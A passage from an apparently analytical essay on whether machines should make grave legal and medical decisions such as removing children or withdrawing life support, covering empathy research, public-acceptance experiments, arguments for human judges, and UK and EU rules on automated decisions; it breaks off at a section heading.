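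In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for these patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. According to the company's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), when a user writes that everything is terrible, a pattern associated with the word "loving" becomes active before Claude begins its sympathetic reply and stays active while it writes. Steering with the patterns for positive emotions also changed the model's preferences.

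So the patterns affect what the model does. This could be useful for testing a machine that helps with sentencing, especially since simply telling GPT-4o to consider sympathy did not make it more lenient. A developer could run the same case with the "loving" pattern strengthened, which nobody can do with a human judge, and see whether the recommended sentence got shorter.

None of this shows that Claude feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that human writing is full of relationships between fear, anger, joy and shame, and a model trained to predict that writing may learn them without having emotions of its own. To continue a letter from a widow, the model needs some representation of grief, and changing that representation will change the letter. Better evidence that the model had its own emotions would be a pattern that followed its own history and circumstances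 and that its training on human emotion concepts could not fully explain. Even that would not prove the model felt anything, because an internal state can affect behaviour without being felt. The experiments don't prove that models feel nothing, either.

### Does empathy need feeling?

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether a model's lack of feeling matters. Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern, Abrol Fairweather and Anat Perry hold that empathy requires feeling, or attention that requires some sacrifice from the giver. Michael Inzlicht, who helped compare GPT-4 with crisis workers, and others hold that the benefits of empathy require neither.

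Some evidence supports each view. The people who chose to wait for a human to read their message, even if they would get no reply, evidently valued the attention itself. A chatbot can talk to a million people at once, so it gives up nothing by listening to one of them. But people also rated replies highly when they knew an AI had written them.

The two sides may be talking about different benefits. A machine can provide comfort and clear information, but it can't make a person feel sure that somebody cares unless it really does care or the person wrongly believes it does.

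A court or a hospital also needs empathy to get the facts about people right. Feeling might help people do this. A judge who is uneasy about a silent child, for example, may look more closely and find out why he is silent. But if a machine noticed just as much without any unease, its lack of feeling would not make its findings worse. The table shows what each of Vos's decisions requires under the rules in England and Wales.

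| Decision | What cognitive empathy has to work out | Where other kinds come in |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a child | What the child feels and needs, and how the parents are likely to behave | The law puts the child's welfare first, and sympathy for a parent can't change whether the threshold is met |
| Withdrawing life support | What the patient would want | The family needs concern, but somebody other than the decision-maker can give it |
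| Loss of control | What the defendant felt, and how grave the provocation was for someone with his history | Jurors should not favour a defendant because they like him |
| Emotional mitigation | Whether the remorse is real, and what prison would do to the offender and his family | The judge may show mercy where the guidelines leave room for it |

None of the four requires the decision-maker to share anyone's feelings. The case for requiring feeling is strongest at sentencing, because a machine that has only learned which circumstances shorten sentences may not be showing mercy. An offender who apologises may also want to be heard by someone his words can move. Even if a machine gave him the right sentence, he might feel that nobody had heard his apology.

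## Whether people accept decisions made by machines

Vos guessed that most people would refuse to let machines make his four decisions. Researchers had already been testing similar claims for years. They usually describe a case, tell some people that a human decided it and others that a machine did, and compare the two groups' ratings. In most of these experiments, people rate the machine's decision as less acceptable or less fair. The gap shrinks, and sometimes disappears, when a person has the final say. Doubts about empathy seem to explain only part of the gap.

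### Parole and surgery

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) describes experiments that tested how Americans and Canadians view machines that decide on parole, surgery and drone strikes. In the surgery case, a boy has been hit by a car and will probably be paralysed. An operation could cure him but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Some participants read that a doctor decided to operate, and others that a computer system did. They rated how acceptable it was for the doctor or computer to make the decision, from 1 to 5.

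| Average acceptability | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Surgery, and the boy died | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Surgery, and the boy recovered | 3.43 | 2.71 |

People rated the machine lower even when the operation succeeded, so they weren't only objecting to bad results. They weren't very happy about the doctor deciding either, perhaps because the doctor would also be doing it without the parents.

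Participants also rated how well the decider could think and feel. In most of the experiments, both ratings helped explain the gap, but when the boy recovered, only the ratings for thinking did. In another experiment, HealthComp spoke in an expressive voice and described itself as having emotions, but this did not make it significantly more acceptable.

Bigman and Gray asked 100 people to choose who should decide about the surgery. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose the doctor, and 64 chose the doctor with advice from HealthComp. Other participants had to choose between the doctor and HealthComp. Only 7% chose HealthComp when both had a 75% success rate, but 72% did when HealthComp's rate was 95%. People who rated just one decider did not find HealthComp more acceptable when its success rate was 95%, although they had also read that doctors average 75%. Accuracy seems to matter to people mainly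 when they have to choose between deciders.

### Divorce, bail and sentencing

If people object to machines making decisions because machines lack empathy, they should object most in emotional cases. Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues tested this in *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (2022), first with 608 Americans and then with another 1,214. Participants imagined that they and their partner had agreed to divorce. They read either a simple version of the case, one with complicated property arrangements, or one with emotional details such as the partner's mental health problems. The judge was either an experienced human or a fully automated AI.

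On a nine-point scale, people's trust averaged about 6.6 for the human judge and about 5.7 for the AI. Emotional details lowered trust in the AI a little further, but in the larger experiment they also lowered trust in the human judge. The complicated property arrangements, however, lowered trust only in the human judge.

People's willingness to take the case to court differed much more. In the larger experiment, it averaged 8.3 out of 11 with a human judge and 5.4 with an AI, even though people expected the AI to be faster and cheaper. Emotional details did not significantly change this gap.

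Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether better procedures would make a machine seem fairer. They had 1,710 Americans read about John Smith, who was refused a refund for a camera, denied bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The stories varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to follow. On a seven-point fairness scale, participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human on average. The gap was not significantly larger for the manslaughter sentence than for the camera refund, which is some evidence against the view that people object to machines mainly where a decision calls for empathy.

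They then repeated the bail case with 5,086 people. The algorithm scored 0.58 points lower on fairness than the human judge. A hearing and clear reasoning each raised the score by about 0.3, and these increases did not differ significantly between human and machine. An algorithm that offered both therefore seemed about as fair as a human judge who offered neither, but less fair than one who offered both. Better procedures can close the gap only if the human court's procedures are worse, as may be true where overworked judges decide cases on paper.

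Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also asked whether the decider had understood John's perspective, which is close to asking about cognitive empathy. They estimate that beliefs about this understanding accounted for only 12% of the gap in the bail case, compared with 27% for beliefs about how thoroughly the decider had considered the facts and 29% for beliefs about accuracy. These estimates depend on strong assumptions. Bail is also largely a matter of prediction, so understanding may matter more when a judge has to weigh remorse. Still, if people object mostly because they think machines are careless or inaccurate, they could come to accept better machines even if those machines had no more empathy.

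These experiments all took place before ChatGPT appeared. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found that people still rated decisions by AI judges as significantly less fair than those by human judges. But people viewed decisions that a human and an AI made together much like human ones.

### When a person has the final say

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that human involvement reassures people. In two experiments, 7,651 people evaluated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. When a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, people considered the decision as fair as one made by a human alone, even if the review was minimal.

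That last detail is worrying. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human check makes a flawed process look legitimate. Most of their participants would apparently be satisfied with the official in Clément's example, who signs whatever schedule the machine has prepared. People may reject a machine's decision and then accept almost the same decision once a person has signed it, so their acceptance is poor evidence that anybody has considered the case properly.

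### The tribunal experiments

In Britain, people have objected to AI in a much smaller role, assisting a judge who still made the decision. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review for the Nuffield Foundation, describes two experiments that Joe Tomlinson and others published in 2025. The participants, selected to be representative of the UK, read about an appeal in a tribunal called the Social Entitlement Chamber, which mainly hears disputes over welfare benefits. In one experiment, with 1,186 people, some read that AI had summarised the case papers for the judge. In the other, with 1,242 people, some read that AI had recorded and summarised the hearing.

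| Share who agreed | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI summary of the papers** | | |
| The judge could make an informed decision | 33.3% | 7.5% |
| The process ensured fairness | 57.9% | 21.7% |
| **AI summary of the hearing** | | |
| The judge could make an informed decision | 30.4% | 19.0% |
| The process ensured fairness | 23.3% | 14.5% |

The top row counts only people who *strongly* agreed, so the total share who thought the judge was well enough informed could be higher than 7.5%. Without AI, 57.9% considered the process fair in one experiment and only 23.3% did in the other, possibly because the review counts strong agreement in some rows and any agreement in others. The drop within each row is therefore more informative than comparisons between rows. AI lowered the ratings on every measure in both experiments, and the summary of the papers lowered them more.

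Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues' participants accepted an AI recommendation, so it is unclear why people would mind an AI summary. Perhaps a summary seems to replace the judge's own reading, whereas reviewing a recommendation sounds like an extra check. Many of the British participants did describe the tools as shortcuts that didn't fit a judge's role.

Nationality may also matter, but it can't be the whole explanation. In a Kenyan survey of 2,246 people, which Sargeant also describes, respondents found decisions equally legitimate whether a human or an AI law clerk had supplied the judge's legal analysis. But British people also accepted AI help in a 2026 study of note-taking in social care, the setting closest to child protection. They trusted AI notes that a person had checked about as much as notes a person had written.

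Sargeant cautions that people may respond differently to real cases than to hypothetical ones. There is very little evidence from real cases. The review mapped 45 AI tools in use or in development in the UK's administrative, civil and family justice systems. Sargeant's accompanying brief reports that only seven have any public evaluation, though the owners of the other 38 may have tested them privately. The review found no study of how an AI-assisted process had affected any individual in a UK justice setting.

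### People who might prefer a machine

Some people may trust a machine more because they expect a human to be prejudiced. The best evidence for this in Sargeant's review is a 2024 experiment with 298 members of the German public and 267 Bavarian judges. After reading about inequality in sentencing, the members of the public became more willing to accept AI in sentencing. The judges, who already knew about the inequality, did not become more willing, and were much more sceptical about AI throughout.

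American evidence on race is less clear. In a 2025 survey of 1,800 people, participants of all races tended to prefer judges who used no AI. Black participants gave somewhat higher legitimacy ratings than white and Hispanic participants. The researchers suggested that some groups may see AI as a corrective to human bias, but these ratings were higher overall, not just for judges who used AI. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues found that human review of an algorithm closed the fairness gap among white participants and conservatives, but only narrowed it among Black liberals. A person who suspects judges of prejudice may also suspect an algorithm that learns from their decisions.

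There is less evidence that people want a machine to spare them a painful choice. Many surrogates interviewed about preference predictors seemed to want help making the choice more than they wanted to avoid it.

None of these experiments covered taking a child into care or withdrawing life support, the two areas where Vos conceded that some people may prefer a machine. A 2024 survey of 105 people in the UK came slightly closer, with 58% willing to use a language model for legal advice on a tenancy problem, 39% for a divorce and 25% for a civil dispute. Reluctance to involve a machine in emotional matters doesn't seem to explain all of these differences, since a civil dispute is usually less emotional than a divorce.

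### Whether younger people mind less

In his Edinburgh speech, Vos said that young people don't think justice has to come from "ageing humans" in "dusty court rooms". He expects them to keep this attitude as they get older. The only survey he cited was about where people get their news.

The available data neither confirm nor refute Vos's view. Sargeant compares attitudes across racial groups and countries, and between judges and the public, but not across age groups. The participants in the experiments by Bigman and Gray and by Yalcin and colleagues were in their mid to late thirties on average, which is young for American adults, and they clearly preferred human deciders. This counts slightly against Vos, but they answered before ChatGPT was released, and an average can hide differences between 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds.

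To test this properly, researchers would need to ask people of different ages about the same cases, then ask them again years later. Someone who doesn't mind at 20 if a machine decides who keeps a child may feel differently once she has a child of her own. Vos expects younger people to want most cases resolved online, but he makes an exception for "the most grave and important circumstances", which would surely include his four decisions.

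People may also come to trust unreliable machines. In an American study covered in Sargeant's review, 15 people tried an AI tool for legal help. Their average trust in it rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6, although it had invented court cases and referred people to the wrong jurisdictions.

### Disliking a machine or waiting two years

For routine cases, Vos predicts that acceptance of machine decisions "will rapidly become automatic" once people realise how much quicker and cheaper they are. The experiments can't really test this, because they compare the machine with a human judge who is available. Participants in Yalcin and colleagues' study expected the AI to be faster, but they weren't told to expect a two-year wait for the human judge.

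Suppose a tenant thinks a judge would be fairer than a machine but needs her deposit back to rent another flat. She will probably take the machine's decision this week over the judge's in two years. She still thinks the judge would be fairer, so a survey that recorded her dislike of machine judges would be accurate but would poorly predict her choice. A better experiment would offer people a machine's decision today or a judge's after one month, six months or two years, and record how long the delay must be before they choose the machine. The jump from 7% to 72% in Bigman and Gray's experiment suggests that many people would give up a human decider for a large enough benefit.

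Delay affects Vos's four decisions differently. A dispute over life support can't wait two years, so courts have to hear it urgently. But a mother whose baby is in foster care loses some of her bond with him every month, and she might accept a machine's decision if that ended the wait sooner. Counting this as evidence that society accepts such decisions would be misleading, because the state is responsible for how long she waits. Vos also warns that heavy caseloads may push courts towards machine-made decisions without enough thought about whether they suit the type of case.

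## The reasons for keeping these decisions human

Even if people came to accept machine-made decisions, there might be good reasons not to let machines make them. Vos (2025), in *What a difference a year makes*, told a legal technology conference that nobody could really tell him why AI should not assess damages for personal injuries. A machine would need a couple of minutes, whereas the wait for a judge might be about two years. He still gave three reasons for hesitating:

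- Courts are a last resort, so once any appeal is over, there is usually no way to correct a mistake.
- Machines will arguably never mimic human emotion, idiosyncrasy, empathy and insight completely satisfactorily.
- A machine decides from the state of intelligence at one moment, without "the application of developing human thought".

If a decision is final, that is a reason to want it to be accurate, whoever makes it. If machines made fewer mistakes than judges, finality would count in favour of using machines. The claim about mimicry depends on how good machines become, but the claim about developing human thought might hold regardless.

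Some arguments for human decision-makers depend on the present limits of AI, but others would apply even to a machine that decided as well as the best judge. Experienced judges who compared its decisions with those of their most respected colleague, without knowing which were which, would find its facts as accurate and its value judgments as sound. Nobody has shown that such a machine exists for any of Vos's four decisions.

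### What a file leaves out

One argument for judicial empathy is that it makes decisions more accurate:

1. A good decision depends on facts about people's lives and feelings that a written file often omits.
2. A decision-maker needs empathy to discover those facts and see why they matter.
3. So a decision-maker with empathy will decide more accurately than one without it.

Susan Bandes, who reviewed the research on remorse, defends a version of this in *Empathy and Article III* (2015). She defines empathy as the ability to imagine being in another person's situation and feel, to some degree, what that person feels. Her model is Jack Weinstein, a federal trial judge in New York. He wrote that a "cold record" can't accurately convey a defendant's expression, how ill he is, or how much his family depends on him, and that many defendants can't put what they feel into words.

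Weinstein looked for information that case files omit. Before sentencing a man who had distributed child pornography as an adolescent, he heard experts on treatment and visited a treatment centre to work out how long a stay should be. An appeal court overturned his sentence, which was below the guidelines. But most of the facts he sought could be written down, so a machine with a fuller file would have them too, and developers could train it to ask for what was missing. Facial expressions are harder to record, but judges seem to read them badly.

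The philosopher Martha Nussbaum connects this attention to detail with mercy. In *Compassion*, Nussbaum (2001) explains that a merciful judge accepts that the offender deliberately did wrong, but examines his whole history to find the obstacles that helped make him someone who could do it. She thinks the court should consider the victim's suffering when it classifies the offence, and the offender's story afterwards. English judges follow roughly this order when they choose a category and then adjust for mitigation.

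On Nussbaum's account, the judge learns from the offender's history that the offender is less to blame than the crime alone suggests, and a machine could perhaps learn this from the same history. *Mercy* (2003), an article in a philosophy journal, instead defends mercy as a form of charity that justifies punishing people less than they deserve. More information about what an offender deserves can't show that he should be punished less than that. Somebody has to choose to be charitable on the community's behalf, and it isn't obvious that a community can delegate that choice to a machine.

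Empathy can also affect what judges take the law to mean. Colby's *In Defense of Judicial Empathy* points out that legal rules are full of tests of reasonableness, and the English test for loss of control is one of them. Henderson's *Legality and Empathy* (1987) argues that empathy best explains *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against racially segregated schools. Henderson also calls *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), which allowed states to criminalise gay sex, a complete failure of empathy. Human judges decided both cases, so requiring a human judge guarantees at most someone capable of empathy.

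A judge who uses empathy well still has to choose between the parties. In *Empathetic Judging and the Rule of Law* (2009), Bandes accepts that empathy shows a judge what is at stake for everyone but doesn't settle whose claim should succeed.

If a machine decided as well as the best judge, accuracy would no longer be a reason to keep human judges, because the machine's decisions would already reflect whatever the judge's empathy revealed. The idea of mercy as charity might still be a reason. For now, accuracy is a decent reason to keep human judges at sentencing, provided they use empathy as Weinstein did, to find things out.

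### Whom empathy favours

The psychologist Paul Bloom, who published a book against empathy in 2016, thinks it leads to bad moral decisions. He means affective empathy, especially sharing other people's pain, and has no objection to kindness or compassion. He told Book Club Babble that people feel empathy for those who look like them, who are attractive or who are their friends, and that it is very hard to feel empathy for anyone they find disgusting or frightening. In Guernica's *The Trouble with Empathy*, he calls empathy "innumerate" because it makes people care more about one girl stuck in a well than about climate change.

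Good intentions may not make empathy impartial. According to an article published by TED, a white American may believe that Black people matter just as much as white people and still empathise more easily with white people. If a judge's empathy depends on things unrelated to the case, and she can't choose to feel it equally for everyone, relying on it will make her less fair.

Suppose two mothers are each trying to stop a court from taking their sons into care, and the boys are in equal danger. One is a teacher who cries quietly and reminds the judge of her own sister. The other swears at the social worker and frightens people. The judge can easily imagine the teacher's grief but has to work at imagining the other mother's. The boys may get less of the judge's empathy than either mother, because children in English care cases usually don't attend court and speak through a guardian and a lawyer.

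The legal scholar John Hasnas, whom Bandes quotes, thinks the law has rules to help judges resist the temptation to relieve people they can see at the expense of people they can't. His example is a judge who protects homeowners from losing their houses and so makes mortgages more expensive for future buyers. In a care case, the unseen person may be the child the court is meant to protect.

Bandes replies that Hasnas confuses empathy with compassion. A judge can understand what a party wants without wishing to help, and can try to understand any party, even a company. In a dispute over a nuclear plant, Judge Weinstein and several jurors put on hard hats and crawled through its boilers and diesel rooms to see how safe it was.

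But Bandes agrees with much of Bloom's complaint. She says that we empathize most easily with people like ourselves, and that judges mistake this for neutrality. She quotes a federal judge, Alex Kozinski, who remarked that no truly poor people become judges. She wants judges to know their own blind spots and the Supreme Court to have justices from more varied backgrounds. Variety helps when nine justices argue with one another, but a single judge usually hears a care case. A more varied judiciary would therefore spread the biases more evenly across families, but it wouldn't remove them from any one family's case.

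Nussbaum also accepts that compassion favors some people over others, and would build its insights into rules and institutions so that nobody has to depend on how a judge feels that day. This is sensible, but it somewhat weakens the case for keeping these decisions human, because a machine can follow rules too.

*Reassessing the Judicial Empathy Debate* (Cormack, 2021) reports another criticism, that empathy may blind judges to the formal logic of the law. This may have happened to the federal judges who were more lenient to the regretful Horvat than to the defiant Vuković.

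These criticisms apply mainly to affective empathy and sympathy, not to a judge who deliberately works out what the frightening mother feels. A machine might also have the same bias, since it could learn it from past judgments. But if the machine decided as well as the best judge, Bloom would have a strong case for using it, because few families get the best judge. Most would otherwise get an ordinary judge, who may like one mother more than the other.

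### A hearing by someone who can understand

A different argument concerns how the state treats people, whatever it decides:

1. Before the state takes something as precious as a child from someone, it owes her a hearing by somebody who can grasp what the loss means.
2. Only a being with conscious experience can grasp that.
3. A machine has no conscious experience.
4. So the state owes her a hearing by a person.

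*The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night* (Neilson, 2026) reports a lecture in which Peter Quinlan, Chief Justice of Western Australia, feared that AI may one day be as learned as judges and reach fairer and more predictable outcomes. He worried that law would then lose its connection with "qualia" (what experiences feel like from the inside) and with the shared understanding between people that created and sustains it, and that it might no longer be recognisable as law.

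Quinlan starts by supposing the machine is excellent, so his worry doesn't depend on present technology. But it is about what would happen to law as a whole, while a mother who is about to lose her son to adoption needs a reason that applies to her.

She might say that a judge with no children still knows what it is like to love someone and to be afraid. A machine could describe her loss better than the judge could and, for all anyone knows, have no idea what any loss is like. Bandes notes that empathy also matters to the person who receives it, because it shows a litigant that the court is interested in and concerned about her. Fake concern would mislead her about how the court regards her.

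In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) tries to meet the need for empathy without giving up machine-made decisions. When American courts decide what procedure the government owes someone, they mainly weigh the person's interests, the risk of error, and the cost. A cheap, accurate machine would easily pass that test, which barely considers whether anyone listened. Coglianese suggests courts define a right to human empathy instead of a right to a human decision. Machines would do the paperwork, giving officials more time for people. One study found that American federal employees spend only 2% of their time communicating with anyone outside their agencies.

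This might work well for someone who needs help understanding why their benefit claim failed. It is much less convincing for the mother. If the official who listens to her can't affect whether she keeps her son, he can console her, but he can't give her a hearing. He could pass on what she says to the machine, or send the case back if the machine has missed something. But as he gains more power to change the result, he comes closer to being the judge.

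The argument holds even if a machine decides as well as the best judge, because it does not depend on humans getting better results. But other considerations can outweigh it. English law puts the child's welfare first, so if the machine protected more children than ordinary judges do, it would be hard to justify leaving some children in danger so that their parents could have a human hearing. If the machine and the judges did equally well, the mother's claim would be very strong.

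### Someone to answer for it

Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court justice, says a judge's work "can never be impersonal". According to Irish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he thinks that judging takes moral and emotional responses as well as logic, and that people are less willing to accept an adverse decision if it seems to come from a machine. The quoted remark also suggests that a grave decision should belong to somebody.

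One possible argument is that when a hospital lets a patient die, there should be a person who can justify the decision, take the blame if it was wrong, and feel how serious it is. A machine can give reasons, but it can't take blame or, as far as anyone knows, feel how serious a decision is, so on this argument a person must make it.

In his Sydney lecture, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026), Vos notes that official guidance in many countries makes judges personally responsible for their decisions, whether or not they used AI. He also says that lawyers who blame a language model for false material in their documents deserve the same sanctions as if they had written it themselves.

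Bandes's work on organisations shows what might happen without such a rule. People find it easier to blame an individual with bad motives than an organisation in which many people each did a little, so complexity can protect an organisation that has done wrong. Suppose a machine predicts that an unconscious man would want his ventilator switched off, the hospital switches it off, and his daughter then finds a letter in which he asked for every possible treatment. The developer can blame the hospital's records, the hospital can blame the officials who approved the machine, and the officials can point to its excellent test results.

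The law could make the hospital liable for every mistake, but compensation wouldn't give a patient's daughter an explanation. A manager who had not considered her father's case could only tell her that the machine is usually right. A doctor who had examined the evidence and agreed with the machine could explain why, but that doctor would also have made the decision.

It is less clear that the person making the decision needs to suffer over it. A doctor who will remember the family may take more care, but one who dreads ending a life may also leave a patient for months on a ventilator that the patient would have refused. English judges have fairly limited accountability for their mistakes. They give reasons and face appeals, but a losing party normally can't sue them.

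Even an excellent machine would make mistakes, so someone would still need to answer for its decisions. That is a reason to have a responsible person who really considers each case, though that person could begin with a machine's recommendation. The claim that the person must also feel the weight of the decision is much weaker, because feeling it may make some decisions worse.

### Law that goes on changing

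Vos's point about developing human thought concerns everyone who will live under the law, including people who never go to court. The law ought to change as people's ideas change, and judges change it partly by deciding cases. A machine that learned from past decisions would tend to repeat them. Vos also fears that people may become unable to check machines' decisions, which would make it very difficult for them to influence future law.

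In provocation cases, a machine that had learned English law in 1954 would still tell jurors to ignore a taunted man's impotence and to require a sudden loss of self-control. It might apply those rules accurately, but they are no longer the law.

The fear that machines would freeze the law depends on their present limits. Developers can retrain machines, and they could train a new model on criticism of a rule as well as on the rulings that applied it. The best judges also recognize when a rule has stopped making sense, so a machine that matched them would do the same.

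People may lose the ability to check a machine's decisions if they stop making such decisions themselves. Judges learn to recognise a bad judgment by writing judgments and having other judges overturn some of them. If nobody did this for 30 years, nobody would be well placed to say whether the machine's latest change to the law of murder was wise. A better machine makes this problem worse, because people have less reason to keep practising. People might also reasonably want to write their own laws, even if a machine could write slightly better ones.

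This argument still holds, but it doesn't require a human to decide every case. Parliament made the largest changes to the law of provocation and could go on making them. Human judges could hear appeals, and juries could decide a random sample of trials, which would also let researchers compare the machine's verdicts with human ones. This argument alone would not entitle a defendant to a human jury, and if the machine were fairer, a defendant chosen for the sample might object to having one.

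### Judging a decision by its results

Supporters of machine judges often reply that people are entitled to the best decision available, whoever or whatever makes it. They argue that researchers can compare the decisions of people and machines without knowing what goes on inside either. If the machine's decisions are better, on this view, insisting on a human judge deprives people of something they should have. Coglianese and the legal scholar Aziz Huq have both made arguments of this kind.

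The inconsistency of human judges makes the argument for machine decisions attractive. Coglianese cites a study of the 15 most active judges in one American disability benefits office, where some granted fewer than 10% of claims and others more than 90%. If two such judges had received the same 100 claims, the outcome for at least 80 people would have depended on which judge they got. Vos counts human idiosyncrasy among the things a machine can't copy, but claimants probably won't value it when their judge rejects a claim that another would have granted.

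A consistent machine would not necessarily make fewer mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of the 100 claims deserve to succeed.

| Invented example | Claims granted | Wrongly granted | Wrongly refused | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 10 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Generous judge | 90 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Consistent machine | 50 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The machine makes decisions fairer by removing the luck of getting one judge or the other, but it makes just as many mistakes. Showing that its decisions are *better* requires knowing which claims deserve to succeed. The right decision is hard to know for disability benefits and harder for a prison sentence. The Supreme Court of Western Australia's *Speeches 2023 to Current* lists a 2023 speech by Quinlan titled "There is no single correct sentence".

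Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, develops this difficulty and uses it against both sides. (Hercules is the ideal judge the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined.) Many opponents of machine judges say that a court owes people an accurate explanation of how it reached its decision, and that modern AI can't provide one. Cox replies that human judges generally don't either, even when they are honest and know their own reasons. They often face *normative uncertainty*, or not knowing what one ought to do, which can remain even when every fact is clear.

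Suppose a judge must decide whether a hospital should withdraw a baby's ventilator. She thinks there is a 60% chance that keeping him alive would be a minor wrong, which she scores at 10, and a 40% chance that letting him die would be a grave wrong, which she scores at 50. The expected wrong is 0.6 × 10 = 6 if treatment continues and 0.4 × 50 = 20 if it stops, so she orders the hospital to continue. Her decision is rational, but her written judgment will probably misstate how she reached it by arguing that the baby's life is worth prolonging, which she thinks is more likely false than true.

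The same case is a problem for supporters of machines, because a developer usually has to choose what a machine should aim at. If the developer simply picks the view that seems more probable, the machine will withdraw the ventilator from this baby and every baby like him, because it ignores how much worse one mistake would be than the other. Cox objects that people who promise better decisions assume they already know what "better" means.

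Both problems can be avoided. The judge could write that she is unsure and explain why she chose the safer mistake. The developer could give the machine both views and their probabilities, though he would then have to defend the 60% and the 50. Cox's objection matters most for a baby like Charlie Gard, and less where there is a fact to discover, such as what an adult patient would have wanted.

The case for judging by results would be strongest if the machine decided as well as the best judge, since most people would then get a better decision than they do now. That case would still have to be weighed against the claim to a human hearing, the need for someone to answer for the decision, and the public's interest in controlling its own law. Vos asked in October 2025 whether an offender ought to be able to choose a machine to sentence him. The offender could give up his own claim to a human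 hearing, but not the public's interest in having people who still know how to pass a sentence.

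## The legal rules on machine decisions in court

An offender in England can't make that choice today. In his Sydney lecture, Vos said that the right to a human judge in criminal, civil, family and administrative cases is "deeply entrenched in our constitutional settlement", and that only legislation could change it. The written rules on AI are less firm, and they cover a machine that decides alone much more clearly than one that advises a person.

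### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers many kinds of decisions, from loans to pensions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has narrow exceptions, including one for explicit consent. An order taking a child into care has legal effects, so the Article appears to stop a machine from making one alone, though Vos says only that it "seemingly" prevents such decisions.

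Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with looser rules that came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation can now let a machine make many significant decisions alone, provided it tells the person affected about the decision and lets her comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

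Those safeguards work for a refused loan because the bank can still grant it later. They don't help an unconscious patient, who can't contest the decision, and human intervention is too late once the hospital has switched off the ventilator.

A stricter rule applies to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. A machine may use such data to make a significant decision alone only if the person has explicitly consented, or if the decision has a legal or contractual basis and there is a substantial public interest in using the data. The rule applies whether or not the decision calls for empathy. It would cover a decision about life support, which always relies on health data, but also a decision about whether a man's bad back entitles him to a benefit.

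### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. High-risk systems are legal but carry extra duties. Recital 61, an explanatory passage in the Act, says that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't impose duties of their own. In his Durham speech, Vos noted that the definition mentions only systems that assist judges, but said he would be surprised if it didn't also cover systems that decided cases themselves.

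The examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classify systems that draft judgments or decisions on small claims as high-risk. A system that transcribes hearings is not high-risk, but it might become so if it also summarised the key arguments. This distinction is sensible, because a summary can leave out the detail that would have changed a judge's mind. A system that only builds a chronology from the evidence isn't high-risk either. So the extra duties on high-risk systems probably wouldn't apply to a program that listed what an offender had done since the offence, but they probably would if it picked out the acts showing remorse.

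The European Commission's *Article 14* contains the current text of the human oversight duty. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

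Courts in the EU don't have to comply yet. The duties were due to apply to systems like these from 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. This date might apply to a program that predicts patients' wishes, if regulators treated it as a medical device.

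The Act does not bind English courts, but Vos warned in his Old Bailey speech that violations of Article 14 by the British justice system could affect EU investment in the UK.

### Could a machine be an independent and impartial tribunal?

The European Convention on Human Rights applies in England. Under Article 6, anyone who faces a criminal charge or has a dispute over their civil rights must get a fair hearing in public, without unreasonable delay. An "independent and impartial tribunal" established by law must hear the case.

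Vos made his fullest case against machines on this point at Durham. He said developers can train a machine to mimic independence, but its programming and learning always dictate its response. He acknowledged that upbringing, environment and education shape human judges too, but said people already allow for those influences when they call a human judge independent. He still saw the crucial difference as machines' inability to actually have emotions or show mercy, though he could see both sides of the question.

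The argument from training is weak, because being shaped by her past doesn't make a judge dependent on anyone now. Courts usually assess independence by looking at how judges are appointed and whether anyone can pressure them, and impartiality by looking for bias. A judge who never laughs or cries could pass both tests. Vos's point about emotion may be a good reason for a right to a human judge, but it doesn't fit easily with the wording of Article 6.

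A better objection is that whoever maintains a language model can retrain it, whereas a government can't rewrite a judge's values before she hears a case against it. A mother fighting a public authority over a care order would want to know who chose the training data and who can change the model. Parliament could put judges in charge of the model and require them to lock its version before a case begins. With protections like these, a machine might one day qualify.

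Vos also saw that if a machine can't be an independent tribunal, as he thought, a court might breach Article 6 every time machine learning informs a judgment. That seems too strong, because a judge who listens to an expert witness is still the tribunal. The same should be true of a judge who reads a machine's summary, provided she makes the decision herself. Article 6 also requires a hearing within a reasonable time, so a long wait for a human judge can itself breach it.

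### What English judges have decided for themselves

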